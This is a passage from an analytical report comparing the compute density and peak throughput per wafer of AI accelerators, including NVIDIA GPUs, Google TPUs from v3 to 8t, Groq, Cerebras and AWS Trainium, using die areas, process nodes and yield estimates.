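GPU designers could also use numbers with fewer bits. Jouppi and colleagues mention NVIDIA's P40, which could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak. The P40 was made on a 16 nm process, more advanced than the TPU's, and arrived too late for their comparison.

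Tensor cores had a larger effect. The H100 can perform 270,336 multiply-add steps per cycle with 16-bit numbers, 108 times as many as a K80 die, but it has only about 11 times as many transistors (80 billion compared with 7 billion). It therefore performs nearly ten times as many multiply-add steps per cycle for each transistor. Part of the gain comes from halving the number of bits, and much of the rest from spreading the overhead of each instruction over many more multiplications.

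A modern data-centre GPU is already fairly specialised by the standards of 2015. A custom chip's remaining advantage therefore depends on how much of the GPU's die still goes to things that training does not need.

### Etched's 3.3 percent

Etched, a start-up designing a chip that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, puts the wasted share very high. It says that only 3.3 percent of the transistors on an H100 multiply matrices and that programmability takes up the vast majority of a GPU's area. The company has an obvious interest in this claim, but it published the calculation:

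528 tensor cores × 512 multiply-add circuits × 10,000 transistors = 2.7 billion transistors

Dividing by the H100's 80 billion transistors gives 3.4 percent, so Etched's arithmetic is about right. But the 80 billion figure covers the whole die, including 48 tensor cores that NVIDIA switches off, and the calculation leaves those cores out. Counting all 576 tensor cores raises the share to 3.7 percent.

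The least reliable number in the estimate is the 10,000 transistors per multiply-add circuit. The tensor cores also perform twice as many steps per cycle in FP8, support sparsity and several other number formats, and need circuits to hold and route their inputs. If these additions tripled the transistors per multiply-add circuit, the share would be 11 percent. NVIDIA has not published the tensor cores' area, so Etched's figure is best read as a low estimate for the multipliers alone.

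A component's share of a chip's transistors also differs from its share of the area, because memory cells pack more tightly than logic, while the circuits that connect a die to HBM and other chips take up a lot of area for few transistors.

The calculation does support part of Etched's argument. The H100's die has about 132 MB of cache, registers and other fast memory. At the usual six transistors per bit, these account for 6.6 billion transistors, or 8 percent of the total. Multipliers and memory cells together make up perhaps an eighth to a fifth of the transistors. Some of the rest are in circuits that a transformer does not need, such as those for double-precision arithmetic. But a transformer chip would still need some version of the circuits that schedule work, carry data between cores, connect the die to HBM, and do the steps between matrix multiplications.

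Adding multipliers also raises the demand for memory. Suppose a chip holds a square block of running totals, t numbers wide, and adds to all of them at each step. With 16-bit inputs, each step reads 4t bytes and performs 2t² FLOP, so the chip performs t/2 FLOP per byte read. The H100 can perform 295 FLOP in the time its HBM takes to deliver one byte. To keep its tensor cores supplied with data from HBM, t must be at least 590, and the block of totals takes up 1.4 MB at 32 bits each. A chip with seven times the compute and the same HBM would need a block 4,100 numbers wide, which would take up 68 MB, more than the H100's 50 MB of enabled shared cache. The designer could use faster HBM instead, but the extra memory controllers would also take up area.

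Etched's reasoning implies a roughly sevenfold gain over the H100 for a chip laid out like the first TPU, because such a chip would give a quarter of its area to multipliers, compared with the 3.7 percent Etched calculated for the H100. Google's whole TPU v7 accelerator has only about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Either the H100's tensor cores take up a much larger share of its area than Etched's figure suggests, or memory, wiring and power keep real chips from using the space for more multipliers, and probably both are true.

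### What GPUs have dropped and TPUs have added

NVIDIA has started to remove some circuits that AI does not need. Scientific simulations often require double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, but neural networks do not. In Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 update of Blackwell, NVIDIA cut double-precision speed from about 37 TFLOP per second to little more than 1 and raised dense FP4 speed by about half. The number of transistors stayed the same, so much of the space for the faster FP4 circuits probably came from removing double-precision circuits. But FP4 is mainly useful for running models, so training gains less from the change than the increase in peak speed suggests.

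Google's custom chips also contain circuits that language models hardly use. Recommendation systems look up entries in enormous tables, called embeddings, that are scattered across memory. A systolic array doesn't help with these lookups, so Google added separate processors called SparseCores, which take up about 5 percent of the die in its fourth-generation TPU. Companies design custom chips to suit their own businesses, and Google's includes ranking videos and advertisements.

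Some generality may even save area. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) argues that the chips it studies, which combine many accelerators, could be much smaller if each accelerator were slightly more flexible. An AI training chip performs fewer separate tasks, so it would probably save less area.

### Compute density in other specialised chips

Other companies have specialised in ways that lower compute density. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the peak speeds of several AI chips by their silicon area. Groq's chip, designed to run language models with little delay, had 0.11 times the H100's density. SambaNova's SN40, a grid of compute and memory units that software can rearrange, had 0.40 times the H100's density. Cerebras' wafer-sized chip was about level with the H100.

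On-chip memory explains part of Groq's low density. The chip has no HBM and stores a model's weights in 230 MB of memory on the die, which can deliver 80 TB per second, about 24 times as much as the H100's HBM. This helps when generating text one word at a time, because the chip has to read all the weights for each word. But the memory takes up area that could have held multipliers. It is also small, and Golden and colleagues calculate that hosting a model with 70 billion weights can take from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the type. The H100 stores its weights in HBM, which is made on other wafers, so a cap on logic wafers alone would cover Groq's memory but not the H100's HBM.

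Memory alone cannot explain Groq's low compute density, because Cerebras' chip has more memory for its size. It holds 44 GB on 46,225 mm², or almost 1 MB per square millimetre. Groq's die, at about 725 mm², holds only a third as much per square millimetre, yet its compute density is a tenth of Cerebras'.

The process node, which Golden and colleagues do not adjust for, accounts for much of the difference. Groq's chip uses a 14 nm process, while the H100 and Cerebras' chip both come from TSMC's 5 nm family. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit on a 12 or 16 nm process takes up about five times as much area as it would at 5 nm.

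The peak speeds also use different number formats. For the H100, Golden and colleagues use 1,979 TFLOP per second, which is its speed with dense 8-bit or sparse 16-bit numbers. The Groq and SambaNova speeds appear to be for dense 16-bit numbers. With the H100's dense 16-bit speed, the ratios double to about 0.2 for Groq and 0.8 for the SN40. Adjusting for the node as well would bring Groq roughly level with the H100. That adjustment is too generous to Groq, since memory shrinks less than logic on newer nodes, but it shows that little of the ninefold gap is due to the design.

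The comparison probably favours Cerebras too much. To reach its stated peak of 125,000 TFLOP per second with 900,000 cores at about 1.1 GHz, each core would have to perform 63 multiply-adds per cycle in 0.05 mm², or one for every 0.0008 mm². The H100 uses about 0.003 mm² of die for each. A fourfold advantage is implausible for a chip with so much memory, so the stated peak probably counts multiplications by zero, which the cores can skip. For dense training, Cerebras' compute density may be well below the H100's.

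### Diminishing returns to specialisation

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to find out how much of the progress in specialised chips came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip's area, process node, clock speed and power should allow. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted from its transistors, and called the result the chip specialisation return.

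Fuchs and Wentzlaff's clearest example is Bitcoin mining, because miners run one fixed calculation. The performance per area of custom mining chips rose 510-fold in a few years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for better design (the specialisation return). Miners had already made the large, one-time gain from specialisation when they switched from general-purpose processors to custom chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a similar pattern in graphics, where GPU frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations but the specialisation return stayed between 1.0 and 1.6. In video decoding, the best chips had a lower return than the earliest one.

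Neural networks looked more promising. Performance on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, rose about 24-fold, and the specialisation return reached 6. But the return was no longer rising among the fastest designs, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured.

If AI training follows the same pattern, the one-time gain came from dedicated matrix units and narrower numbers. TPUs had both first, but NVIDIA's GPUs now have them too, so a custom chip launched today could gain only from whatever improvements remain. The paper offers limited support for this reading. Its neural network measurements cover only FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire, and no chips built for training. It also assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nm, but chipmakers have since moved to 3 nm. AI also changes more than Bitcoin mining does. Narrower number formats kept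 raising peak speeds long after the first matrix units appeared, though GPUs have benefited as much as custom chips.

*Defying Moore* criticises the earlier paper for its thin treatment of deep learning and is more optimistic. It presents Galileo, a specialised AI chip that exists only as a simulation. One version, on a 12 nm process, would match the peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's 7 nm A100 GPU with a die of 498 mm² instead of 840 mm². The article describes this as a 1.7-fold saving in area.

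The saving comes from Galileo's higher clock speed, which is 2.4 GHz compared with 1.4 GHz for the A100. Both chips use about 0.0075 mm² of die area per multiplier, based on the number of multipliers implied by their peak speeds. Galileo's design is more compact, however, because it uses a 12 nm process, in which a circuit takes up about 2.5 times as much area as in the A100's 7 nm process. The simulation suggests that, on the same process, specialisation could fit roughly 2.5 times as many multipliers into the same area. A manufactured chip might not achieve this, because the interfaces to HBM shrink less than logic and a high clock speed uses more power.

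Galileo had less of an advantage over the H100. A version with the same compute would have been too large for a lithography machine to print. The largest feasible version reached 590 TFLOP per second, compared with 756 for the slower PCIe version of the H100. In simulated training, it was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average but slower on BERT, the tested network most like today's language models. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's use of FP8, which Galileo could also adopt.

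Memory limits what either kind of chip can gain from more multipliers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) concludes that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the only constraint. In measurements on an A100 in *Defying Moore*, operations limited by compute took up 73 percent of BERT's training time. If a specialised chip performed those operations seven times as fast and everything else at the same speed, training would take 0.27 + 0.73/7 = 0.37 of the original time. A sevenfold increase in compute density would then make training only about 2.7 times as fast.

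## Google TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs compared by process generation

A newer process node fits more multipliers into each square millimetre whatever the design, so a fair comparison pairs each TPU with a GPU from a similar node. TPU v3 competed with NVIDIA's V100, and TPU v4 with the A100. TPU v5p and its successor Trillium (also called v6e) pair with the H100, and Ironwood (v7) with the B200, the first Blackwell GPU. Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, will compete with Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation after Blackwell.

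TPU v3 and v4 had a higher compute density than their NVIDIA rivals, v4 by 21 to 28 percent. TPU v5p clearly trailed the H100. Trillium probably led the H100 with 16-bit numbers but trailed it with 8-bit ones. Ironwood probably leads the B200, though its newer process node may explain part of the lead. Google has not disclosed enough about the TPU 8t to rank it against Rubin.

The main obstacle to comparing the chips is incomplete data on die area. NVIDIA published exact areas for the V100, A100 and H100, but Google gave only upper limits for TPU v3 and v4 and none for later TPUs. Where the area is uncertain, the table gives a range for it and corresponding ranges for density and peak speed per wafer.

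Every peak in the table is for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in BF16 for all chips except the V100, which supports only the older FP16. The last column applies the per-wafer formula with the same assumptions for every chip: a usable wafer diameter of 294 mm, 0.001 defects per mm² with moderate clustering (α = 3), a packaging yield of 97 percent, and a quarter of each die unable to tolerate a defect.

| Chip | Node | Compute die area (mm²) | Basis for the area | Peak (TFLOP/s) | TFLOP/s per mm² | Peak per wafer (thousand TFLOP/s) |
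|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 | Disclosed | 125 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| TPU v3 | 16 nm | Under 700 | Upper bound | 123 | At least 0.18 | At least 7.2 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 | Disclosed | 312 | 0.38 | 14.6 |
| TPU v4 | 7 nm | 570 to 600 | Upper bound, plus Google's comparison with the A100 | 275 | 0.46 to 0.48 | 19.8 to 21.1 |
| H100 | 5 nm family | 814 | Disclosed | 989 | 1.21 | 47 |
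| TPU v5p | 5 nm family | 500 to 858 | Estimated from a smaller TPU | 459 | 0.53 to 0.92 | 20 to 42 |
| Trillium | 5 nm family | 500 to 858 | Estimated, similar to v5p | 918 | 1.07 to 1.84 | 41 to 84 |
| B200 | 5 nm family | 1,600 to 1,716 (two dies) | Estimated from the lithography limit | 2,250 | 1.31 to 1.41 | 50 to 55 |
| Ironwood | Undisclosed | 858 to 1,030 (two dies) | Estimated from a photograph | 2,307 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 102 to 127 |

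### TPU v3 and the V100

TSMC developed the V100's 12 nm process from the 16 nm process used for TPU v3, and the two have nearly the same transistor density. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists TPU v3 at 123 TFLOP per second on a die of less than 700 mm², so its throughput per mm² is at least 14 percent higher than the V100's.

TPU v3 has 65,536 multipliers, in four grids of 128 by 128, while the V100's tensor cores can perform 40,960 multiply-adds per cycle. The TPU has at least 1.9 times as many multipliers per square millimetre. But its clock runs at 940 MHz and the V100's at up to 1,530 MHz, so its advantage in peak speed per square millimetre is much smaller.

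Google added half of those multipliers without moving to a new node. According to slides by Jouppi, who led the design of the first TPU, engineers reworked the physical layout of TPU v2 to fit a second matrix unit into each core. A TPU's density on a given node therefore depends on layout effort as well as architecture.

### TPU v4 and the A100

This is the best-documented pair. Both chips use a 7 nm process and both entered production in 2020, and Jouppi and colleagues give the figures for both. The densities are:

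A100: 312 ÷ 826 = 0.378 TFLOP/s per mm²

TPU v4: 275 ÷ 600 = 0.458 TFLOP/s per mm², or more if the die is smaller than 600 mm²

TPU v4's lead over the A100 in compute per mm² is therefore at least 21 percent. Some reference tables list the TPU v4 die as smaller than 400 mm², which would give it 1.8 times the A100's compute per mm², but that figure probably belongs to TPU v4i, a smaller chip for running models. Jouppi and colleagues say the A100's die is about 40 percent larger than TPU v4's, which puts TPU v4 at about 590 mm². If "about 40 percent" means 35 to 45 percent, the die is between 570 mm² and Google's limit of 600 mm², and the lead is 21 to 28 percent.

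The lead per wafer is larger. With the TPU at 600 mm², the calculation is:

A100: 59 gross dies × 0.819 die yield × 0.97 packaging yield × 312 = 14,600 TFLOP/s

TPU v4: 86 gross dies × 0.864 die yield × 0.97 packaging yield × 275 = 19,800 TFLOP/s

The TPU wafer supplies 36 percent more peak compute than the GPU wafer. The TPU's smaller dies leave less silicon unused at the wafer's edge, which adds about 6 percent to the TPU's lead, and they have fewer defects per die, which adds about 5 percent.

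This result depends on whether Google can use imperfect dies. Patel and Kostovic (2023) say in *TPUv5e* that Google cannot salvage defective dies the way NVIDIA does, partly because it does not sell slower versions of each chip. They say NVIDIA can use more than 90 percent of its AI dies. If Google had to discard every TPU v4 die with a defect, its yield would fall to 58 percent and the wafer's peak to 13,300 TFLOP per second, 9 percent less than the A100 wafer's. The TPU stays ahead only if its yield is above about 64 percent, or 70 percent if NVIDIA's yield is 90 percent. TPU v3 would also lose its lead over the V100 if only flawless dies were usable. The TPU's lead in density is therefore better established than its lead per wafer.

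TPU v4 has 131,072 multipliers, while the A100 performs 110,592 multiply-add steps per cycle. The TPU's die is also smaller, so it has about 1.7 times as many multipliers per square millimetre. The difference in clock speed again makes the gap in peak throughput per square millimetre smaller than that. TPU v4 runs at 1,050 MHz, while the A100's peak is calculated at 1,410 MHz, a speed it does not hold throughout training.

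The TPU's lead is also much larger per transistor than per square millimetre. TPU v4 has 22 billion transistors and the A100 has 54 billion, so the TPU has 2.2 times the peak speed per transistor. But the A100 has about 65 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 37 million on the TPU. A wafer cap would limit area, so the per-transistor comparison would overstate the TPU's advantage under one.

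A third 7 nm chip, Graphcore's MK2, was designed for AI but delivers a fifth less compute per mm² than the A100. Jouppi and colleagues list it at 250 TFLOP per second on 832 mm², or 0.30 TFLOP per second per mm². Like Groq's chip, it has no HBM and uses much of its die for on-chip memory, in this case 900 MB.

### Why TPU v5p fell behind the H100

The move to TSMC's 5 nm family helped NVIDIA far more than it first helped Google. The H100 performs 2.4 times as many multiply-add steps per cycle as the A100 on a slightly smaller die, and its compute density is 3.2 times as high. TPU v5p appears to have no more multipliers than TPU v4. Google Cloud's documentation page *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists v5p at 459 TFLOP per second in BF16, and XPU.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?* gives its clock speed as 1.75 GHz. These figures imply 131,072 multipliers, so all the gain over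 TPU v4 came from a faster clock.

Google has not disclosed v5p's die area, but it can be roughly estimated from the smaller TPU v5e. Patel and Kostovic put v5e at about 325 mm², with one core and four matrix units, and describe the larger fifth-generation TPU as having two cores. Doubling v5e's area gives about 650 mm². The true area could be smaller because some circuits need no second copy, or larger because v5p has more memory and network connections. A range from 500 mm² to the lithography limit of 858 mm² covers most plausible sizes.

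TPU v5p trails the H100 throughout that range. To match the H100's compute density, its die would have to measure 378 mm². That is implausibly small, because the die would be only 16 percent larger than v5e's but hold twice as many matrix units. To match the H100's compute per wafer, v5p would need a die of about 450 mm², which is also implausibly small. TPU v5e, at 197 TFLOP per second, has half the H100's compute density.

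Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, give three reasons why Google's chips had modest peaks until recently:

1. Google valued reliability over speed. Chips that run close to their limits fail more often, and a failed chip does no work while the company still pays for it.
2. Google's main AI workload until 2023 was recommendation systems for search and advertising. These perform fewer operations on each byte they fetch than language models do, so extra multipliers would often have waited for data.
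3. Google used most TPUs itself and had little reason to advertise a high peak. NVIDIA and AMD sell their chips to others and state the highest speed they can justify.

Google's figures only partly support the claim about recommendation systems. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the category that includes recommendation models made up 27 percent of TPU use in April 2019 and 24 percent of training on TPU v4 in October 2022, when transformers accounted for 57 percent of that training. But chip design takes years, so the earlier mix of work probably influenced v5p more. The third reason, how companies rate their chips, would lower a TPU's stated peak without making the chip slower.

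Patel and Kostovic add a financial reason. NVIDIA's high profit margins make the purchase price the largest part of a customer's costs, so it makes sense to run the H100 faster, even though it then uses twice as much power as TPU v5p. Google gets its chips through Broadcom at a much lower margin, so electricity and networking make up more of its total cost, which favours smaller chips that use less power. On this account, v5p's low density was largely a choice, and Google had room to increase it.

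### How Trillium doubled the peak

Patel and colleagues say that Google's Trillium TPU uses the same N5 node as the v5p and a similar silicon area, but has twice the peak speed and uses significantly less power. They attribute these gains to Trillium's larger systolic arrays, which are grids of 256 by 256 cells instead of 128 by 128, so each has four times as many cells.

Larger grids save area because data enters a systolic array only along its edges. Four 128 by 128 grids have the same 65,536 multipliers as one 256 by 256 grid but twice the total edge length, so the single large grid needs half as many connections to on-chip memory. The matrices in large language models are usually big enough to fill the large grid.

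The documented number of grids does not fully explain the doubling. Google Cloud lists two 256 by 256 grids in each Trillium chip, which makes 131,072 multipliers, the same number as in v5p's eight smaller grids. To reach its official peak of 918 TFLOP per second with those, Trillium would need a clock speed of 3.5 GHz, twice v5p's, which is hard to reconcile with its lower power use. Four grids would reach the same peak at v5p's 1.75 GHz. Trillium may have more multipliers than documented, or each listed grid may do twice as much work per cycle as its dimensions imply, so the contribution of the larger grids is uncertain.

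Google also economised on memory by giving Trillium two HBM stacks, which deliver 1,638 GB per second, compared with 2,765 GB per second for v5p. Trillium can perform 560 FLOP for each byte its HBM delivers, compared with 166 for v5p and 295 for the H100. Having fewer memory connections probably left more of the die for arithmetic. Patel and colleagues say the small memory made Trillium painful for inexperienced users, but they consider the chip excellent value for those who can split a model well across many chips.

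Trillium has more 16-bit compute per mm² than the H100 if Trillium's die is smaller than about 755 mm². At 650 mm², it would have 16 percent more compute per mm² and 25 percent more per wafer. The per-wafer lead would disappear if Google could use only defect-free dies.

The result reverses for 8-bit training. The H100 doubles its speed in FP8, but Google Cloud lists the same 918 TFLOP per second for Trillium in FP8 as in BF16. Trillium's die would have to be smaller than 378 mm² to match the H100's FP8 speed per unit of die area, which would contradict its similarity to v5p. Leading labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers, so this comparison is probably more relevant than the BF16 one. The H100 also came out two years before Trillium, which adds to NVIDIA's advantage.

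### Ironwood and the B200

Ironwood brought Google level with NVIDIA on speed per accelerator. It was the first TPU to run FP8 faster than BF16, and Google Cloud lists peaks of 2,307 TFLOP per second in BF16 and 4,614 in FP8. XPU.pub calls its FP8 speed on par with Blackwell's, while Patel and colleagues find it about 10 percent slower than the GB200. Both are right, because NVIDIA rates the standard B200 at 2,250 TFLOP per second in BF16 and the higher-power version in its GB200 system at 2,500.

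If each of the B200's two dies measures between 800 mm² and the lithography limit of 858 mm², the chip has 1,600 to 1,716 mm² of compute silicon.

Ironwood also has two compute dies, but they seem to be much smaller. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) estimates from a photograph that the pair is a little larger than the lithography limit for one die. If the pair exceeds that limit by up to a fifth, its total area is 858 to 1,030 mm². The memory layout provides a rough check. Ironwood has four HBM stacks on each side of the dies, and Epoch AI assumes that each stack is 11 mm wide, so the dies probably have a combined height of about 44 mm. If both are square, their total area is about 970 mm².

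On these estimates, Ironwood has 1.6 to 2.1 times the B200's compute density. Using the GB200's higher peak reduces the lower figure to 1.4. Ironwood's lead per wafer is about twofold. Even if Google could sell only flawless dies, an Ironwood wafer would still lead, with 72,000 to 94,000 TFLOP per second compared with 50,000 to 55,000 for a B200 wafer with salvage. Ironwood's smaller dies contribute to this lead, and Google Cloud says that switching to two dies made the chip cheaper and more efficient to manufacture.

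The estimate of Ironwood's die area, made by eye from a photograph, could be badly wrong, but the area can't exceed the 1,716 mm² that two dies of the maximum size would cover. At that area, Ironwood's density would still be 1.34 TFLOP per second per mm², within the B200's range. Ironwood is therefore at worst about level with the B200 in BF16 and FP8.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that Google does not give a process node for Ironwood. Epoch AI counts the B200 as part of the 5 nm family, but says only that the leading accelerators from all four major designers use 3 or 5 nm dies. If Ironwood uses a 5 nm process, the comparison is fair and Google's design has a large advantage. If it uses 3 nm, part of its lead comes from TSMC's newer process. Assuming 3 nm fits 1.3 times as much of a typical mix of logic and memory into the same area, the design alone would then account for a lead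 of about 20 to 60 percent.

The comparison also leaves out some of Google's silicon. The Next Platform identified three more chiplets in the photograph and thought they handled the links between TPUs. NVIDIA's compute dies include the circuitry for links between GPUs. Including the three chiplets would lower Ironwood's density.

NVIDIA would erase Google's lead if labs moved most of their training to FP4. Blackwell is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, reaching 9,000 TFLOP per second on the standard B200. Ironwood has no FP4 circuits, so according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* it handles FP4 at the same rate as FP8. In FP4, the B200's density is 5.2 to 5.6 TFLOP per second per mm² and Ironwood's is 4.5 to 5.4.

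### The split between TPU 8t and TPU 8i

In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and for running models (the TPU 8i). It had made smaller chips for running models before, but had mostly alternated between the two types. At the Hot Chips conference, Google argued that unused circuits take up valuable area and power (ServeTheHome, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Running models needs more memory per unit of compute than training does, so a chip designed for both includes hardware that one of them doesn't need.

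The specifications from Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, show the difference:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 384 |

The gap is wider per die. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that the 8t has one compute die and the 8i has two, so each 8t die has a peak throughput of 12,600 TFLOP per second and each 8i die about 5,050. If the dies are similar in size, a wafer of 8t chips has 2.5 times the peak throughput of a wafer of 8i chips. How much training a cap on wafers allowed would then depend on how Google divided its wafers between the two chips. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads, so the division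 of work between them is not strict.

In November 2026, Google announced two more systems (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8tx is mainly for running models on confidential data and also suits small training jobs. The 8i Max has twice the compute of the 8i, but it also fits twice the silicon into the same rack space, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. It therefore gets no more compute out of each wafer. Google still listed all four systems as "coming soon" that month, so Ironwood remained its newest TPU in general use.

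Most of the 8t's advance over Ironwood comes from the number format. Its FP4 peak is 2.7 times Ironwood's FP8 peak, but Gupta and Mugazambi say that the new FP4 circuits double the speed of the matrix unit. If the 8t's FP8 speed is half its FP4 speed, or 6,300 TFLOP per second, it is only 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood in FP8. It would reach that speed with a single die, so its FP8 speed per square millimetre would still be at least a third higher than Ironwood's. Part of the gain may come from AI tools, which according to ServeTheHome helped Google save area on both chips and fit in more cores.

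The FP8 figure for the 8t is an inference, since Google has withheld the chip's speeds in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, according to XPU.pub. The figures for the 8i are a reason to be careful with it. heise online reports a peak of 11.6 million TFLOP per second in FP8 for a full cluster of 1,152 8i chips, or about 10,100 per chip. Google states the same number for FP4, so either the 8i is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, or one of the labels is wrong.

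### TPU 8t and Rubin

Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists Rubin's peak as 35,000 TFLOP per second per accelerator for FP4 training, 2.8 times the 8t's figure. NVIDIA also advertises 50,000, but that figure is for running models, so it doesn't apply here. But Rubin has two compute dies near the lithography size limit, while the 8t has one. Rubin's compute dies total 1,600 to 1,716 mm², so its density is 20.4 to 21.9 TFLOP per second per mm² in FP4.

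Google has not disclosed the area of the 8t's compute die. ServeTheHome describes the 8t as the smaller of the two new chips, with six HBM stacks to the 8i's eight. StorageReview also gives six, and dividing the 8t's 216 GB by six gives 36 GB per stack, the same as on the 8i, so six is almost certainly correct, although heise online counts only four. If three stacks sit on each side, each row is about 33 mm long, so a compute die that connects to all of them is unlikely to be very small. The table therefore uses three areas between 500 mm² and the limit of 858 mm², with the same yield assumptions as before.

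| Assumed area of the 8t's compute die | TFLOP/s per mm² (FP4) | Density compared with Rubin | Peak per wafer compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 25.2 | 1.15 to 1.24 times | 1.34 to 1.48 times |
| 650 mm² | 19.4 | 0.89 to 0.95 times | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| 858 mm² | 14.7 | 0.67 to 0.72 times | 0.65 to 0.72 times |

The 8t leads in density if its die is smaller than about 575 mm² and trails if it is larger than about 620 mm². Per wafer, it leads below 630 mm² and trails above 675 mm². If the die measured around 650 mm², the rough estimate for v5p's die, neither company would have a clear lead per wafer.

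The ranking could also change with the number format. If both chips halve their speed each time the number of bits doubles, the ratios in the table also hold for FP8 and BF16. But NVIDIA has recently favoured narrow formats over wider ones. In Blackwell Ultra, for example, it gave up double-precision speed for faster FP4. A comparison in FP4 may therefore overstate Rubin's benefit for training that still does much of its work in wider formats.

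Reports also disagree about the 8t's node. Tom's Hardware places both eighth-generation TPUs in TSMC's 3 nm family, which would match Rubin. heise online says TSMC apparently makes at least the compute dies on a 2 nm process. If heise is right, the 8t would have a manufacturing advantage over Rubin, and a tie in density would mean NVIDIA's design used its silicon better.

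## AWS Trainium, AMD Instinct and which silicon is counted

Custom chips vary in how much compute they get from each wafer. Google's recent TPUs get a lot, but Amazon's Trainium2 gets clearly less compute from its silicon than NVIDIA's H100. AMD builds each Instinct GPU from dies made on two process nodes, so the GPU's compute per wafer depends on which wafers count toward a cap.

### Three generations of Trainium

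AWS announced its first training chip, Trainium1, in December 2020. The investment newsletter UncoverAlpha reports that it had about 55 billion transistors on a 7 nm process and that Trainium2 was about 3.5 times as fast, which implies a BF16 peak of about 190 TFLOP per second for Trainium1. The electronics site ALLPCB reports that Trainium1 had 32 GB of HBM. AWS does not appear to have published the die area. To match the compute density of NVIDIA's 7 nm A100 GPU, Trainium1 would have needed a die of about 500 mm², with transistors packed 1.7 times as tightly as the A100's, so its compute density was probably lower.

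The later chips are better documented. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives the peak throughput and memory sizes below, and *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), gives the process nodes. The die areas are estimates.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Node | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 |
| Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 667 | 671 |
| Dense FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | 1,299 | 2,517 |
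| HBM capacity (GiB) | 96 | 144 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Area of both compute dies (mm², estimated) | 800 to 1,240 | 800 to 1,240 |
| BF16 density (TFLOP/s per mm²) | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| FP8 density (TFLOP/s per mm²) | 1.05 to 1.62 | 2.03 to 3.15 |

Trainium3 reaches its FP8 peak only in MXFP8, a format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor. AWS also lists 2,517 TFLOP per second for BF16 with sparsity. Using that figure for dense 16-bit training would overstate the chip's speed nearly fourfold.

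The area estimate is based on the package layout. Each Trainium2 or Trainium3 has two separate halves, and each half holds one compute die and two HBM stacks on its own interposer. Patel and colleagues say the interposer is roughly the size of the lithography limit, 858 mm². Two HBM stacks of 11 by 11 mm take up 242 mm² of that, which leaves at most about 620 mm² for the compute die. If the stacks sit side by side along one edge of the die, that edge is at least 22 mm long, so a die much smaller than 400 mm² would be unusually narrow. The same range applies to both generations because Patel and colleagues say AWS doubled the FP8 speed in the same silicon area.

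Trainium2 has a lower compute density than the H100 throughout this range. The H100, also made on a TSMC 5 nm-family process, delivers 1.21 TFLOP per second per mm² in BF16 and 2.43 in FP8. To match it, each Trainium2 die would have to measure about 275 mm² in BF16 and even less in FP8. If the interposer is larger than Patel and colleagues suggest, the dies could be larger too, which would lower Trainium2's density further. With the same yield assumptions as for the TPUs, a wafer of Trainium2 dies supplies 23,000 to 40,000 TFLOP per second in BF16, compared with 47,000 for a wafer of H100s.

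Trainium3 does better, but only with 8-bit numbers. In BF16 it has at most about two-thirds the density of NVIDIA's B200, despite its newer node. In FP8 it leads the B200 if each of its dies is smaller than about 450 mm² and trails if they are larger than about 480 mm². Its closest custom rival is Google's Ironwood. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* lists Ironwood as a 3 nm chip, so part of its lead over the B200 comes from TSMC's process. Ironwood's estimated FP8 density is 4.5 to 5.4 TFLOP per second per mm², about 1.4 to 2.6 times Trainium3's, so two custom chips on the same node can differ by as much as a custom chip and a GPU.

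### Why AWS accepted a low density

Trainium's matrix units resemble those in a TPU. Each chip has eight cores, and each core has a systolic array of 128 by 128 cells for 16-bit numbers. The chip therefore has 131,072 multipliers, as many as Google's TPU v5p, but AWS spreads them over two dies. It also has a large scratch memory, 224 MiB in Trainium2 and 256 MiB in Trainium3. Separate circuits handle vector operations, single-number operations and communication with other chips. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, consider the separate communication circuits a good design because they avoid taking time away from the matrix units. They also warn that designers have to fix the proportions of such specialised circuits years in advance, so some will sit idle if AI models change.

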